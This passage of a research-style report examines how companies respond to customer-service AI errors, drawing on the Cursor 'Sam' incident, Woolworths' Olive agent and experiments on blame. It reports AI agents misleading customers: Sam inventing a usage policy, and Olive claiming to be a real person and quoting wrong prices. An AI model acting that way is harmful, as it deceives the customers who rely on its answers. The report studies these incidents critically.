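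The same advice still appeared after the incident. In July 2025, a customer called v-machine asked in *macOs with virtualized Fedora* about switching between two installations of Cursor. The answers were again that two or three computers were fine as long as only one was in use at a time.

Going by these answers, Cursor did have some limit on simultaneous use, but not on the number of devices, so Sam's version was still wrong. A programmer who used a desktop at work and a laptop at home was within the rules, and Truell was right to reassure such users. But he told customers they were "free to use Cursor on multiple machines" without mentioning simultaneous use. The customer with ten machines running at once could have taken that as permission, and then lost access to the account for what the system classed as abuse.

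The people who answered on the forum wrote as though they worked for Cursor, but they may have been describing how the software behaved rather than a formal policy. Either way, customers had heard three versions of the rule, from Sam, the forum and Truell. A company in this position should check its correction with whoever enforces the rule, because customers will rely on the correction too.

### What the critics objected to

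Goldman judged that Truell's response "seemed like too little, too late". By the time it came, the thread was well on its way to going viral, as Fisher pointed out, and many customers had already announced they were leaving. Truell's three hours was still faster than the response from Air Canada, which was arguing with its passenger even after three months.

A more serious complaint was that Cursor had not told customers that Sam was a machine. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, made this point in a LinkedIn post that Goldman quotes. She also argued that an AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, so the company's leaders are responsible for them.

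After Truell explained that a bot had written the answer, customers no longer had reason to think that Cursor was squeezing them for extra subscriptions. But they also learned that "Sam" was software, and The Star reports that some got even angrier when they found out what had happened. If an organization gives its agent a human name and doesn't disclose that it is software, it will have to admit both the error and the agent's identity when the agent makes a mistake. The labels on AI replies addressed the complaint about disclosure better than the apology did.

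The original Reddit post was also deleted, according to NDTV and eWeek, but neither says who deleted it. It would mean little if the customer took it down, but if moderators removed it while customers were still complaining, it would look like an attempt to hide the story, even if the company had nothing to do with it.

Others criticized Cursor's support in general. Melanie Warrick, who co-founded a healthcare startup, told Fortune that she had reported a persistent error the week before and kept getting the same canned, probably AI-written reply. She stopped using the feature. An apology for Sam's answer would not have helped her, because she couldn't get a useful answer at all.

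### Did the apology work?

Nobody has published a count of the customers who left. Goldman's article opens with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only "reports of users cancelling their subscriptions". eWeek reported that some customers threatened to cancel, and The Star reported that some did. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, mentions cancellations in its title but qualifies them with "reportedly" in its description.

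Even an exact count would not show whether Truell's reply worked, because the customers quoted in the coverage were reacting to the invented rule, at least some of them before he had written anything. To judge the reply, we would need to know how many of them changed their minds after it.

By the end of 2025, there was little visible sign of the reputational damage that Fisher suggested might prove the most serious long-term harm to Cursor. According to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025), the company was worth $29.3 billion by December 2025, had more than 300 employees, and had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue the month before. It also still trusted AI with support work. Truell told a conference that AI was handling about 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees.

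Cursor's growth doesn't show whether the apology worked, because revenue was rising fast enough to hide almost any damage. It went from $100 million to $1 billion in about seven months, or roughly 1.1% a day. If the incident had cost Cursor 5% of its revenue overnight, the company would have made up the loss in about five days. The true rate may have been lower, since Cursor could have reached $100 million some time before April, but even at half that rate the recovery would have taken less than ten days.

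Demand for AI coding tools was also rising quickly, for reasons that had nothing to do with customer support. By March 2026, Garfinkle (2026), in *The rise and uncertain future of 29 billion AI coding startup Cursor*, was less sure of the company's prospects. Crediting Truell's 70 words for the billion dollars makes no more sense than blaming an email from Sam for that uncertainty.

### Woolworths fixes a script

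Woolworths also changed its agent after complaints, but apparently without apologizing. Roche (2026) reports in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* that the supermarket had expanded the agent, Olive, in January 2026 in partnership with Google Cloud. By late February, customers were complaining about their phone calls with it. Olive asked one customer for a date of birth and then rambled that its mother was born in the same year, according to RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster. Customers also heard fake typing sounds, and one reported that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person".

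Woolworths' statement, quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, first bolstered Olive's reputation by saying that it had been around since 2018 and that feedback had been "very positive". It then explained that a team member had written the remarks to make Olive more personal. The Sizzle's *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* reports that the spokesperson attributed the remarks to this scripting, not to AI hallucination.

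Woolworths told customers that a person had written what looked like an AI's invention, whereas Truell had attributed an apparent company decision to a machine. In SCCT, a deliberate human choice normally attracts more blame than a technical fault, so Woolworths' explanation seems an odd one to volunteer, but it was probably just true. It may also have been less alarming for a company that, as the website OverSixty reported, had told investors it would turn Olive into a "market-leading conversational shopping companion". Woolworths could easily delete an employee's stale joke, but a new AI system that made up relatives would raise doubts about everything else it told shoppers.

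Woolworths said it removed the script because of "customer feedback", which treats the remarks as a matter of taste. The University of Sydney article mentions no apology. The company's New Zealand business did apologize for a more ordinary mistake, a shelf label with the wrong unit price. A spokesperson told Consumer NZ, a consumer organization, that Woolworths had replaced the label and apologized "for any confusion this may have caused". Truell apologized for almost exactly the same thing, which suggests the phrase is routine.

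Olive's remarks about its mother irritated people but did not misstate a policy. Its wrong prices did, and Woolworths offered much less in response to those. It told reporters it was looking into the problem, while Olive's page still carried a warning that the assistant "may make mistakes". That was a reasonable reply for the first day, but checks had found that Olive got some prices right and others wrong, and shoppers still could not tell which to trust. Woolworths also did not say what would happen if somebody had relied on a wrong price.

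### Naming the AI without blaming it

When a restaurant burns a meal because its oven is faulty, the waiter can truthfully say so and then either bring another plate or charge for the burnt one. The explanation is the same in both cases, but the fault becomes the customer's problem only if they have to pay for the burnt meal.

Organizations have the same choice with their AI agents. BMW Toronto and Cursor each told a customer that a chatbot had made an error, and then did very different things about it:

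| Response | Cause the organization named | What the organization did |
|---|---|---|
| BMW Toronto, in its first phone call | The chatbot | Withdrew the offer |
| BMW Toronto, after CBC's inquiry | An employee's miscommunication, which misled the chatbot | Paid the price the chatbot had offered |
| Cursor | The AI support bot | Corrected the rule, refunded at least one customer, and labeled AI replies |
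| Woolworths, on Olive's remarks | A script that an employee wrote | Removed the script |
| Woolworths, on Olive's prices | None at first | Investigated |

Saying that an AI made the error shifts responsibility only when the organization uses that as a reason to owe the customer nothing. The salesperson at BMW Toronto did this by treating the chatbot's error as grounds for withdrawing the offer. Truell, by contrast, cited a similar error to explain why customers should ignore what they had been told, then described what his company was doing about the logouts.

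Leaving out the AI could have misled Cursor's customers. If Truell had written only "We gave you the wrong information", they might have assumed that an employee had misread a real policy, and they would not have known to doubt other emails from Sam. Customers need to know that an AI was involved so they can decide which of its earlier answers to check.

An organization can accept an error and still word the admission badly. Truell's sentence, "This is an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot," leaves out who deployed the bot. He could have included that with a few more words, for instance "We use an AI agent to answer support emails, and it gave you a false answer." This version gives the same cause but makes clear that the company chose to use the agent. An experiment could test whether customers notice the difference.

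### Why acceptance looks safer than it may be

Cursor and Woolworths seem to have come out better than Air Canada did, with no adverse ruling or order to pay. That fits SCCT's advice to accept responsibility for preventable errors. But an error is much easier to accept when the organization has little to lose by accepting it. Cursor had to give up a rule it did not want, and Woolworths had to delete some jokes. Air Canada and BMW Toronto, which at first refused to accept their errors, had more to lose. The airline faced a claim for C$880, and the dealership's chatbot had offered about C$7,000 more than the dealership wanted to pay. Cursor and Woolworths may have had a milder aftermath because of what they said, or because their customers had less money at stake.

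The BMW Toronto case comes closest to a fair comparison, because the dealership responded to the same error in two different ways. But CBC's inquiry came between the two responses, so the public heard about a company that had backed down under pressure. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the dealership had paid on the first day.

The cases that reach the press also make acceptance look slower than it usually is, and the most successful acceptances may be private emails that no researcher has seen. Cursor's reply became news because the complaint had spread for three hours before the company responded. If a support employee had caught Sam's first false answer and written back ten minutes later with the correct rule and an apology, BrokenToasterOven would probably have had nothing to post.

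## Do people blame an organization less when a machine made the error?

Some of Cursor's customers grew angrier when they learned that software had invented the one-device rule. Nobody knows how they would have reacted if a human employee had sent the same email, but researchers can test this kind of difference in experiments. They describe the same mistake to two groups, tell one that a person made it and the other that a machine did, and compare what each group thinks of the company.

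The answer matters for SCCT, which treats technical faults as accidents and human errors as preventable. If people are more lenient about machine errors, an organization might be able to explain an error instead of apologizing for it. Experimental results are mixed. Most of the experiments that found leniency used simple programs that did not talk to anyone, and the leniency largely disappeared when the program was more like today's AI agents.

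### Why people might excuse a machine

The main evidence for leniency comes from *When Algorithms Fail*, in which the marketing researchers Srinivasan and Abi (2021) report eight experiments, along with a preliminary one and a test of announced supervision. They started from the theory of mind perception, which holds that people use two capacities to judge whether something has a mind and what that mind can do. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pleasure, and agency is the capacity to intend and act, which includes planning, remembering and telling right from wrong.

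People place less blame on those who have less agency. Courts, for example, hold a defendant with diminished mental capacity less responsible for a crime. Srinivasan and Abi predicted that people would see less agency in an algorithm than in an employee, so they would hold it less responsible for the harm and therefore think less badly of the company.

It's doubtful that people blame a company less just because they hold its machine less responsible. Holding the machine less responsible could help the company, or it could leave the company as the only party to blame. A driver whose brakes fail doesn't blame the brakes, but may well blame the garage that serviced them the day before.

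### The size of the advantage

In the preliminary experiment, 403 adults read about an invented firm called HMS Investments. One group read that the firm was in crisis because a "financial algorithm program" had made an error that lost customers money. Another read that a financial manager had made the error. A third group read only that the firm used strong algorithms to reduce risk for its clients, and a fourth read only that it used employees to do so. Everyone then rated the firm on seven-point scales such as bad to good, with higher scores being better.

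The firm scored 4.55 after the algorithm's error and 3.63 after the manager's. Without an error, it scored 5.55 with algorithms and 5.31 with employees, a difference that could be due to chance. So the participants didn't simply prefer firms that use algorithms. The algorithm's error still lowered the firm's score by 1 point, compared with about 1.7 points for the manager's.

That 0.92-point gap is the largest that Srinivasan and Abi found in brand attitude, and it is probably too large to be typical. When they told nearly the same story about HMS Investments to new participants in Study 3, the gap was 0.62. In the other comparisons with a plain algorithm, it was about half a point.

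| Experiment | Score after human error | Score after algorithm error | Algorithm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary: lost investments | 3.63 | 4.55 | 0.92 |
| Study 2: faulty cruise control | 4.17 | 4.59 | 0.42 |
| Study 3: lost investments, unnamed algorithm | 3.63 | 4.25 | 0.62 |
| Study 3: algorithm named Charles | 3.63 | 3.74 | 0.11 |
| Study 4: offensive tweets, ordinary algorithm | 4.20 | 4.76 | 0.56 |
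| Study 4: algorithm that learns from data | 4.20 | 4.21 | 0.01 |
| Study 5: college admissions, objective task | 3.99 | 4.46 | 0.47 |
| Study 5: college admissions, subjective task | 4.28 | 3.76 | −0.52 |
| Study 6: fashion stylist, no interaction | 3.37 | 3.82 | 0.45 |
| Study 6: fashion stylist, interaction | 3.48 | 3.41 | −0.07 |

Giving a rating takes little effort, so three of the experiments measured what people did. In Study 1a, an electronics retailer had advertised a Covid fundraiser with a headline about the "Chinese Virus". The 157 participants could donate part of their $1.50 payment through the retailer. They gave an average of about 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. All of them had read that the retailer apologized and changed the headline, so the source of the error mattered even after an apology.

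Study 1b comes closest to a misstatement of policy. An advice website had given poor young couples wrong financial advice, and the 233 participants could then help the site by contributing career advice. They contributed an average of 3.19 items if an algorithm had made the mistake and 2.49 if an employee had, as counted by one of the researchers. There is an error somewhere in these figures, because the paper gives the overall average as 2.52, but it would be about 2.8 if the two groups were of similar size.

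In Study 1c, the participants experienced the error themselves. Students typed out a newspaper article and were then told that a glitch in Qualtrics, the survey software, had lost their work. Of those told that an algorithmic error was to blame, 64.3% agreed to do the task again, compared with 42.1% of those told that Qualtrics' managers were to blame. This is much more convincing than a study using a story about a fictional firm, because the students really had wasted their time.

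### Does mind perception explain it?

Srinivasan and Abi tested their explanation in Study 2, using a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles with a cruise control fault. Consistent with this explanation, the 251 participants rated the algorithm lower than employees on agency (3.65 out of 7, compared with 4.87) and held it less responsible (4.53, compared with 5.11).

However, the predicted chain from agency to responsibility to the company's rating accounts for only about 0.13 points of the 0.42-point gap. The paper's coefficients also show that, among participants who held the source equally responsible, those who saw more agency in it liked the company more. Multiplying the coefficients along that path gives the human error an advantage of roughly 0.38 points. On balance, the algorithm's lack of agency seems to have counted against the company, and most of the algorithm's overall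 advantage came from something Study 2 did not measure.

Srinivasan and Abi acknowledge that their explanation is partial and that other processes may be involved. Their evidence for it also consists of correlations among answers that people gave a minute apart, so it can't establish what caused what. The leniency is better supported than the theory, since it appeared in every experiment with a plain algorithm doing an objective or unspecified task, including two that the researchers had registered in advance.

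### A name, a capacity to learn, and a conversation

If people are lenient because an algorithm seems mindless, they should be less lenient when it seems more like a person. Srinivasan and Abi tried several ways of making an algorithm seem more human.

In Study 3, 372 people read about an error made by HMS Investments' manager, its algorithm, or its "financial algorithm program Charles". Naming the algorithm was enough to remove most of the advantage the firm had when an algorithm, rather than a person, made the error. People rated the firm 3.74 after Charles's error and 3.63 after the manager's. From a possible $5 bonus, they offered to donate an average of $2.05 to a food charity through the firm after the unnamed algorithm's error, $1.60 after Charles's and $1.57 after the manager's.

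It's less clear why the name mattered. Participants rated Charles as barely more human than the nameless program (4.26 against 4.15 on the seven-point scale). They may have been irritated that a firm gave a friendly name to software that lost people's savings, in which case they were reacting to the firm's marketing rather than to any mind they saw in the software.

In Study 4, Twitter's choice of which tweets to show had put offensive content in front of users. Twitter scored 4.76 when an algorithm had made the mistake. When the text said that Twitter used machine learning algorithms and explained that these learn from past data, the score was 4.21, almost the same as when employees had made the mistake.

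In Study 6, 328 students read that a fashion retailer's stylists, either human or algorithmic, had misled customers into buying expensive clothes that did not suit them, and that the customers wanted refunds and threatened to sue. The retailer fared better with an algorithm than with human stylists when the algorithm chose the clothes from a form. When the algorithm worked with the customer on the choice, the retailer scored 3.41, compared with 3.48 for human stylists.

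A conversational AI agent usually has all three features. It has a name, such as BMW Toronto's Quinn or Cursor's Sam, it runs on a language model that learns from data, and it interacts with customers. None of the experiments combined the features, so a company whose agent has all three might fare no better than it would after a human error, and it might fare worse.

These near-ties are also less precise than they look. Study 3 had about 124 people in each group, too few to rule out that Charles kept an advantage of around half a point. The interaction in Study 6 was also weak. Participants rated communication between stylist and customer at 3.51 out of 7 when the two were supposed to interact and 3.04 when they were not. Someone who has chatted with an airline's agent for ten minutes has had much more interaction than that.

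### Stating a rule is an objective task

In Study 5, 400 people were told that a university had wrongly rejected hundreds of Asian American applicants. The error was either in using test scores, an objective task, or in judging qualities such as likability, courage and kindness, a subjective one. The university scored higher when an algorithm rather than employees made the error in the objective task (4.46 against 3.99), but lower in the subjective task (3.76 against 4.28).

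Stating a policy seems objective, because a fare is either refundable or not and checking takes no intuition. On this evidence, people might be more forgiving of an AI agent that misreads a refund table than of one that decides whether a passenger's grief is serious enough for an exception.

This is less reassuring because customers often ask about their own circumstances, which turns a question about a rule into a question of judgment. To answer "Can I get a refund if my father is dying but hasn't died yet?", someone has to decide what the rule is for. The two versions of Study 5 also differed in more than objectivity. In one, the error was rating Asian Americans lower on likability, which sounds like prejudice. In the other, it was using the wrong test scores, which sounds like a clerical mistake. People may have been reacting to the prejudice.

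An agent's answer about a refund is both objective and interactive. Study 5 suggests that people would still blame the company less than for a human's error because the task is objective, but Study 6 suggests that they wouldn't because it is interactive. Srinivasan and Abi didn't test the two conditions in combination, so their experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

### Blaming the source and blaming the firm

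The responsibility questions in Study 2 were about "the source of the error at Fiat Chrysler". In the human version, that source was the company's employees, so rating their responsibility was close to rating the company's. In the algorithm version, it was software, and a low score for software doesn't show how responsible people thought Fiat Chrysler was. Srinivasan and Abi acknowledge in their limitations that they did not distinguish between blaming the algorithm, its designer and the company that chose to use it.

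The participants seem to have made that distinction anyway. In Study 1a, they rated how far a human at the retailer had caused the error. Those who had read that an algorithm designed the advertisement still gave 5.81 out of 7, compared with 6.29 from those who had read that managers designed it. In the later experiments, the scores for a plain algorithm ranged from 4.15 to 4.49, slightly above the middle of the scale. So most of these people were comparing an error that people had made directly with one that people had made through software, rather than with a purely mechanical error.

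The experiments also predate ChatGPT. Srinivasan and Abi published them in 2021, and none of their algorithms held a conversation in natural language. In a small test at the time, people rated algorithms 4.47 for agency and humans 5.95. If people now see more agency in software that can argue with them about a refund, the theory predicts less leniency than in 2021. But people have also learned that chatbots make things up, and they may expect such mistakes or resent companies that risk them, so we can't tell from the 2021 results whether people would be more or less lenient today.

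### Experiments with the opposite result

Other researchers had people deal with the machine themselves, and mostly found that its failures were worse for the company than a human's. *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden, 2023) reports three experiments on failed customer service. Customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human agent did, and they mainly felt frustrated.

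Pavone and colleagues agree with Srinivasan and Abi that people see the machine as mindless. Their participants thought that a chatbot has no intentions and no control over what happens, and did not consider it responsible. In Srinivasan and Abi's paper this perception protects the brand, but in Pavone and colleagues' account it exposes the brand to blame, because responsibility passes to the company.

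In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble* (Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, 2025), 286 business students in Asia imagined trying to book a restaurant table and saw a chat in which the agent couldn't handle the request. The agent was a person, a chatbot with a human name and picture, or a plain chatbot. The students then rated how strongly they would avoid the restaurant. Avoidance was 5.31 out of 7 when the agent was a person, 5.62 when it was the humanlike chatbot and 5.95 when it was the plain chatbot.

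These differences were clear only when the dinner was for an important occasion, a wedding anniversary, with little time left to book. The figures behind that result are odd:

| Agent that failed | Avoidance, ordinary dinner | Avoidance, important dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.54 | 5.04 |
| Humanlike chatbot | 5.63 | 5.61 |
| Plain chatbot | 5.86 | 6.02 |

Higher stakes hardly changed the chatbots' scores, and, surprisingly, the human's failure did less damage at the important dinner than at the ordinary one. Kuanr and colleagues interpret this to mean that chatbots make critical failures worse, but the students could equally have sympathized with an employee who was trying to help with an anniversary.

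*Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* (Cai, Heo and Yan, 2025) found that a human agent softened people's negative evaluations after a failure, while a chatbot aggravated them. The study used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person typically plays the part of the machine so that the researchers can control what it says. In four experiments on self-service machines, *To err is human* (2021) similarly found that customers got angrier at a machine's mistakes than at an employee's, and that empathy reduced their anger only toward the employee. Ryoo, Jeon and Kim (2024) state a similar conclusion about robots in the subtitle of *The blame shift*, "Robot service failures hold service firms more accountable".

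Not every study of chatbots fits this pattern. Gaetano (2021), in *People Dislike Chatbots, But Forgive Them More Often When Something Goes Wrong*, reported on two experiments at the University of Göttingen with 200 people each. Participants contacted an energy provider by online chat to update their address. All of them talked to a chatbot, but only half were told so. Gaetano reports that people forgave a chatbot more readily when the service went wrong. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone and only the label changed, so this is a cleaner test of the label than the restaurant experiment, where the plain chatbot also spoke in the third person. However, the participants who weren't told may have thought they were dealing with a human who was unusually slow to understand.

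### Why the experiments disagree

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the studies put people in different positions. Most of Srinivasan and Abi's participants read about a company's troubles and had lost nothing, while the restaurant experiment asked people to picture their own ruined evening. If this explanation is right, the customers an organization misinforms and the people who read about it may react differently. The invented airline's passenger could be furious that a machine misled her, while people who read about it in the news dismiss it as a computer glitch.

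Personal loss can't be the whole explanation, because the students whose typing vanished were also more forgiving of an algorithm. But those students had not been talking to it, and Srinivasan and Abi found no advantage for the algorithm in the interactive half of Study 6 either, so conversation may matter more than loss.

The failures also differed in kind. A customer whose chatbot can't book a table is stuck, and is partly angry about having no person to turn to. A misstatement of policy seems fine to the customer at the time. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a clear and welcome answer, and the trouble began months later, when human employees refused to honor it. Frustration at being stuck with a machine is a poor guide to how people react in that situation. The wrong financial advice in Study 1b is a closer match, and people in that study reacted less harshly when an algorithm made the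 error.

The result also depends on which human the machine is compared with. In several of Srinivasan and Abi's experiments, the human error was made by managers, whose decisions people readily treat as the company's own. In a service chat, the human is a frontline employee, and customers can put the error down to one person having a bad day. People could therefore blame a company less for a chatbot's error than for a manager's, but more than for a clerk's. This can't explain all the findings, since Study 1b described the human as "an employee" and still found leniency toward the algorithm. An experiment could test the explanation by attributing the same error to a manager, a clerk and an AI agent.

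The researchers also asked about different outcomes. Pavone and colleagues asked about responsibility, Kuanr and colleagues about avoiding the brand, and Srinivasan and Abi mostly about whether the company was good or bad. People can hold a company fully responsible for its software and still like the company. A 2021 study by Huang and Philp looked at another outcome, complaining to others. According to Kuanr and colleagues, it found that people were less willing to complain about a bad recommendation from an AI than about one from a human.

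The seemingly contradictory findings on humanlike machines are easier to reconcile. A human name hurt HMS Investments, whereas humanlike features helped the restaurant and, Pavone and colleagues suggest, may reduce the blame on a company. In both experiments that report figures, making the machine more humanlike brought people's reaction closer to their reaction to a human. That hurts a company if people are more lenient toward a machine than toward a human, and helps it if they are harsher.

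This pattern has exceptions. *Blame the bot*, which combined real chats from an international telecommunications company with four experiments, found that when customers were already angry, humanlike chatbots lowered their satisfaction, opinion of the firm and intention to buy. *To Err Is Human(-oid)* found that people expect more warmth from humanlike robots and are more dissatisfied when the service process goes wrong and the warmth is missing. A customer who comes back to dispute a refused refund is likely to be angry, so a cheerful agent with a first name is probably a poor choice for that conversation.

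Studies of self-driving cars also conflict. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. They think that whether people blame the machine more or less depends on the comparison.

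### Where the blame goes

When people blame a company less, they either blame someone or something else more, or blame everyone less. To find out where the blame goes, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the organization that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

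In the first round, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. In the second round, that fault shifted to the victim or the user instead of the organization in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. Someone who relies on a false refund rule is both the user and the victim, so a customer could be blamed in either role. But the researchers had deliberately written the cases so that victims shared some of the fault. In the fake kidnapping, for instance, the victim had failed to verify the call. Jurors would have much less reason to blame a passenger who believed an airline's own website.

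Asking for percentages also means that people can blame one party more only by blaming another less. When researchers ask about each party separately, people can blame the machine without blaming anyone else less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants who saw the AI as a main cause of harm were still inclined to hold its developers causally responsible. Adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. The study concerned developers, and an airline that buys a chatbot is in a different position. Still, the results are another reason to doubt that people will excuse a company because they blame its machine.

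Many organizations also have employees who check or supplement what an agent tells customers, and people may then blame the employee instead of the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) used examples such as a bank where an AI model and an employee, working as a team, had rejected qualified loan applicants from a protected group. People tended to hold the human member responsible, even when that meant taking responsibility themselves. BMW Toronto's second explanation, that an employee's miscommunication had misled Quinn, describes a similar team. If the finding also holds in customer service, an employee who approves an agent's answers may be blamed for the agent's errors.

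## Does blaming the AI, its supplier or the customer reduce the damage?

In the experiments by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, people judged a company more leniently after an algorithm's error, but they learned about the algorithm from the researchers, not from a company trying to excuse itself. In a real dispute, customers usually hear the cause from the organization, which has an interest in the answer. They may forgive an error a little more because a machine made it, but still think worse of a company that uses the machine to escape responsibility.

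An organization can blame its AI agent, the supplier that built the agent, or the customer who used it. All three are forms of scapegoating, and blaming customers for misusing the system is called mirroring. The few experiments so far give little reason to think that scapegoating protects an organization better than accepting the error, and none of them involves a company disowning a false refund rule.

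### Why it might work

Weiner found that people get angry when they think someone could have controlled the cause of a bad outcome. If an airline can persuade people that it could not have stopped its chatbot from inventing a refund, they should be less angry, and under SCCT its reputation should suffer less. An airline that blames its supplier similarly claims that it bought a defective product in good faith. If the airline blames a customer for tricking the chatbot, it presents itself as a victim.

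Companies can shift blame more easily for AI errors than for most failures, because few people know how a company's chatbot works. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues questioned 58 consumers, who couldn't agree on who was responsible for a chatbot. The same paper cites earlier work suggesting that denial can protect a company's reputation in complicated situations by making people hold it less responsible.

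*Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) lists five attitudes that shape how consumers react to AI failures. One is a tendency to blame the AI first, so a company that blames its chatbot may only be agreeing with its customers. But another is to blame companies more when they overstate what their AI can do. After New York's mayor promised business owners "accurate and correct information" from the city's chatbot, the city could hardly excuse its false answers as normal for a chatbot.

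### Why it might backfire

An organization that blames its chatbot invites the obvious question of who deployed it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that organizations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept. The paper warns that it is tempting after an AI failure to talk as though the model had been the organizational actor, and recommends asking instead what the surrounding system allowed the model to do. If an agent states a false refund rule, even a reporter with no technical knowledge can ask why it was able to state a rule that nobody had checked against the fare conditions.

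Claiming a lack of control also suggests that the cause will persist, so customers will expect more false answers. If the airline says it has fixed the problem, customers can ask why it didn't fix it earlier. The airline will find it hard to reduce both anger about this error and worry about the next one with the same excuse. DPD partly avoided this difficulty when it explained why its chatbot swore, because the faulty update it blamed was only a day old.

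*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier research in which robots that accepted responsibility kept users' trust better than robots that blamed something external. One of the robots that accepted responsibility said, "There was a failure in my speech module." That is somewhat different from an airline blaming its chatbot, because the speech module is part of the robot. The comparison would favor the airline only if customers saw the chatbot as separate from the airline. Participants in the chatbot study distinguished among the code, the programmer and the company, so they could accept that the code had failed and still hold the company responsible.

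The public may also be less willing to blame an AI than an organization expects. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* notes that people distrust algorithms and are generally good at shifting blame away from themselves, yet its participants still held the human in a human-AI team responsible. However, the experiments concerned members of a team, not a company's public statement.

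### What 23 real failures can show

Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them, and the media coverage. They concluded that several responses from existing crisis frameworks can be effective, while others tend to fail. They also found that, to mitigate the crisis, companies exploited uncertainty about who was accountable, for example through mirroring.

These were real crises with real press coverage, which no experiment with an invented company can offer. But companies choose their responses to suit the facts. If they blame customers only when customers plainly provoked the failure, coverage of those cases might be mild even if the company's statement had no effect. The study also covers only 23 companies, so an even split among five strategies would leave fewer than five cases of each. And press coverage is only a rough guide to what customers think.

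Blaming others may do little to reduce the damage, even when they deserve it. In 2016, for example, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot meant to talk like an American teenager and learn from the people it met. According to Live Science's *32 times artificial intelligence got it catastrophically wrong*, users bombarded Tay with offensive material, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft blamed the users and removed it in less than a day. The users did deserve some blame, but Live Science still calls Tay a touchstone example of an AI project going wrong, probably because Microsoft had decided to let strangers teach its bot in public. We can't tell whether people would have judged Microsoft even more harshly if it hadn't blamed the users.

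### Denial, excuse and apology after a biased hiring tool

*The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) reports the closest test of blaming the AI. In this experiment, 532 American adults read about an invented company, Hexxa, and rated it. They then read a news report that Hexxa's AI recruiting tool favored male candidates, read one of three responses, and rated the company again.

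In the denial, Hexxa said it had never used the tool to evaluate applicants. In the excuse, it conceded that the tool may have been biased but called this "an unintended consequence of the algorithm's design" and said outside data had introduced the bias. In the apology, it promised to stop using the tool and bring in outside experts.

Choi also varied how much care the company expressed. Some statements had no such language, some expressed general sensitivity to people's feelings, and some added a plan of action that included $2 million and research with the University of Pennsylvania. The scores below are for Hexxa's reputation afterwards, on a seven-point scale where higher is better:

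| Response | No care language | Some care | Strong care and a plan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.83 |
| Excuse, blaming the tool's design and data | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 | 4.15 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 | 5.02 |

The apology did best overall and left people most willing to recommend the company. Willingness to support the company scored 4.61 after the apology, 3.50 after the excuse and 3.30 after the denial. The excuse without any care language had the lowest reputation score of all. An organization that says "our AI was biased, but that's how it was built" may do no better than one that denies everything.

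However, the apology and the denial differ by less than the overall scores suggest when neither includes care language. The apology scored only 0.47 points higher, and with about 60 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Adding strong care and a plan to the apology raised its score by 1.65 points, more than three times that gap, so these additions seem to have mattered more than the apology itself.

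The statements also differed in ways that make it hard to isolate the effect of blaming the AI. Even the plain apology promised to stop using the tool, while the plain excuse promised nothing. The plain excuse also dismissed the bias as "small issues" that "might happen from time to time". Choi left that remark out of the versions with more care, so part of the jump from 3.66 to 4.36 may have come from removing it. The plain excuse therefore doesn't show how people would react to a company that blamed its AI without belittling those harmed.

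Oddly, the apology raised Hexxa's reputation from 4.02, before participants knew about the biased tool, to 5.02. They had only just heard of Hexxa, and probably learned more about it from its eager promise to fix hiring than from its short profile. An airline that people have flown with for years should not count on ending up with a better reputation after a chatbot scandal.

In Choi's earlier paper on the same scenario, denial did worst, and apology and excuse did not differ significantly, according to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*. Choi took this to mean that acknowledging the problem is itself vital. The later experiment found that apology did much better than excuse, so the two studies agree only that denial is a poor choice when the AI did go wrong.

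### More recent tests

Myroniuk (2026), in *Crisis communication of Big Tech firms during AI-related ethical scandals*, asked 389 people to rate how three real companies had responded to AI-related scandals. Amazon, which had deflected, scored lowest on every positive measure. OpenAI scored highest on trustworthiness, accountability and sincerity. But the companies had different scandals and reputations, so respondents who already disliked Amazon could have rated it low whatever it had said.

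OpenAI also scored highest for "ethics washing", which means talking about ethics to improve one's image. People apparently rated its response the most sincere of the three but still suspected it of managing its image. Participants in a study like Choi's may similarly give a response a good score while having considerable doubts about it.

Neither study has a company blame a generative AI agent for giving a customer false information, and studies that directly compare doing so with simply accepting responsibility are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2026) draws on existing studies to propose a theory of why an algorithm's involvement sometimes protects a brand while a chatbot's failure sometimes turns the blame on the firm. It proposes that people assign responsibility separately to the AI, its developer, the organization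 that deployed it, the vendor and the user, and that the division depends on the incident. Torkestani and Mansouri consider the evidence stronger on immediate reactions, such as blame and trust, than on lasting reputation or sales.

### Blaming the customer politely

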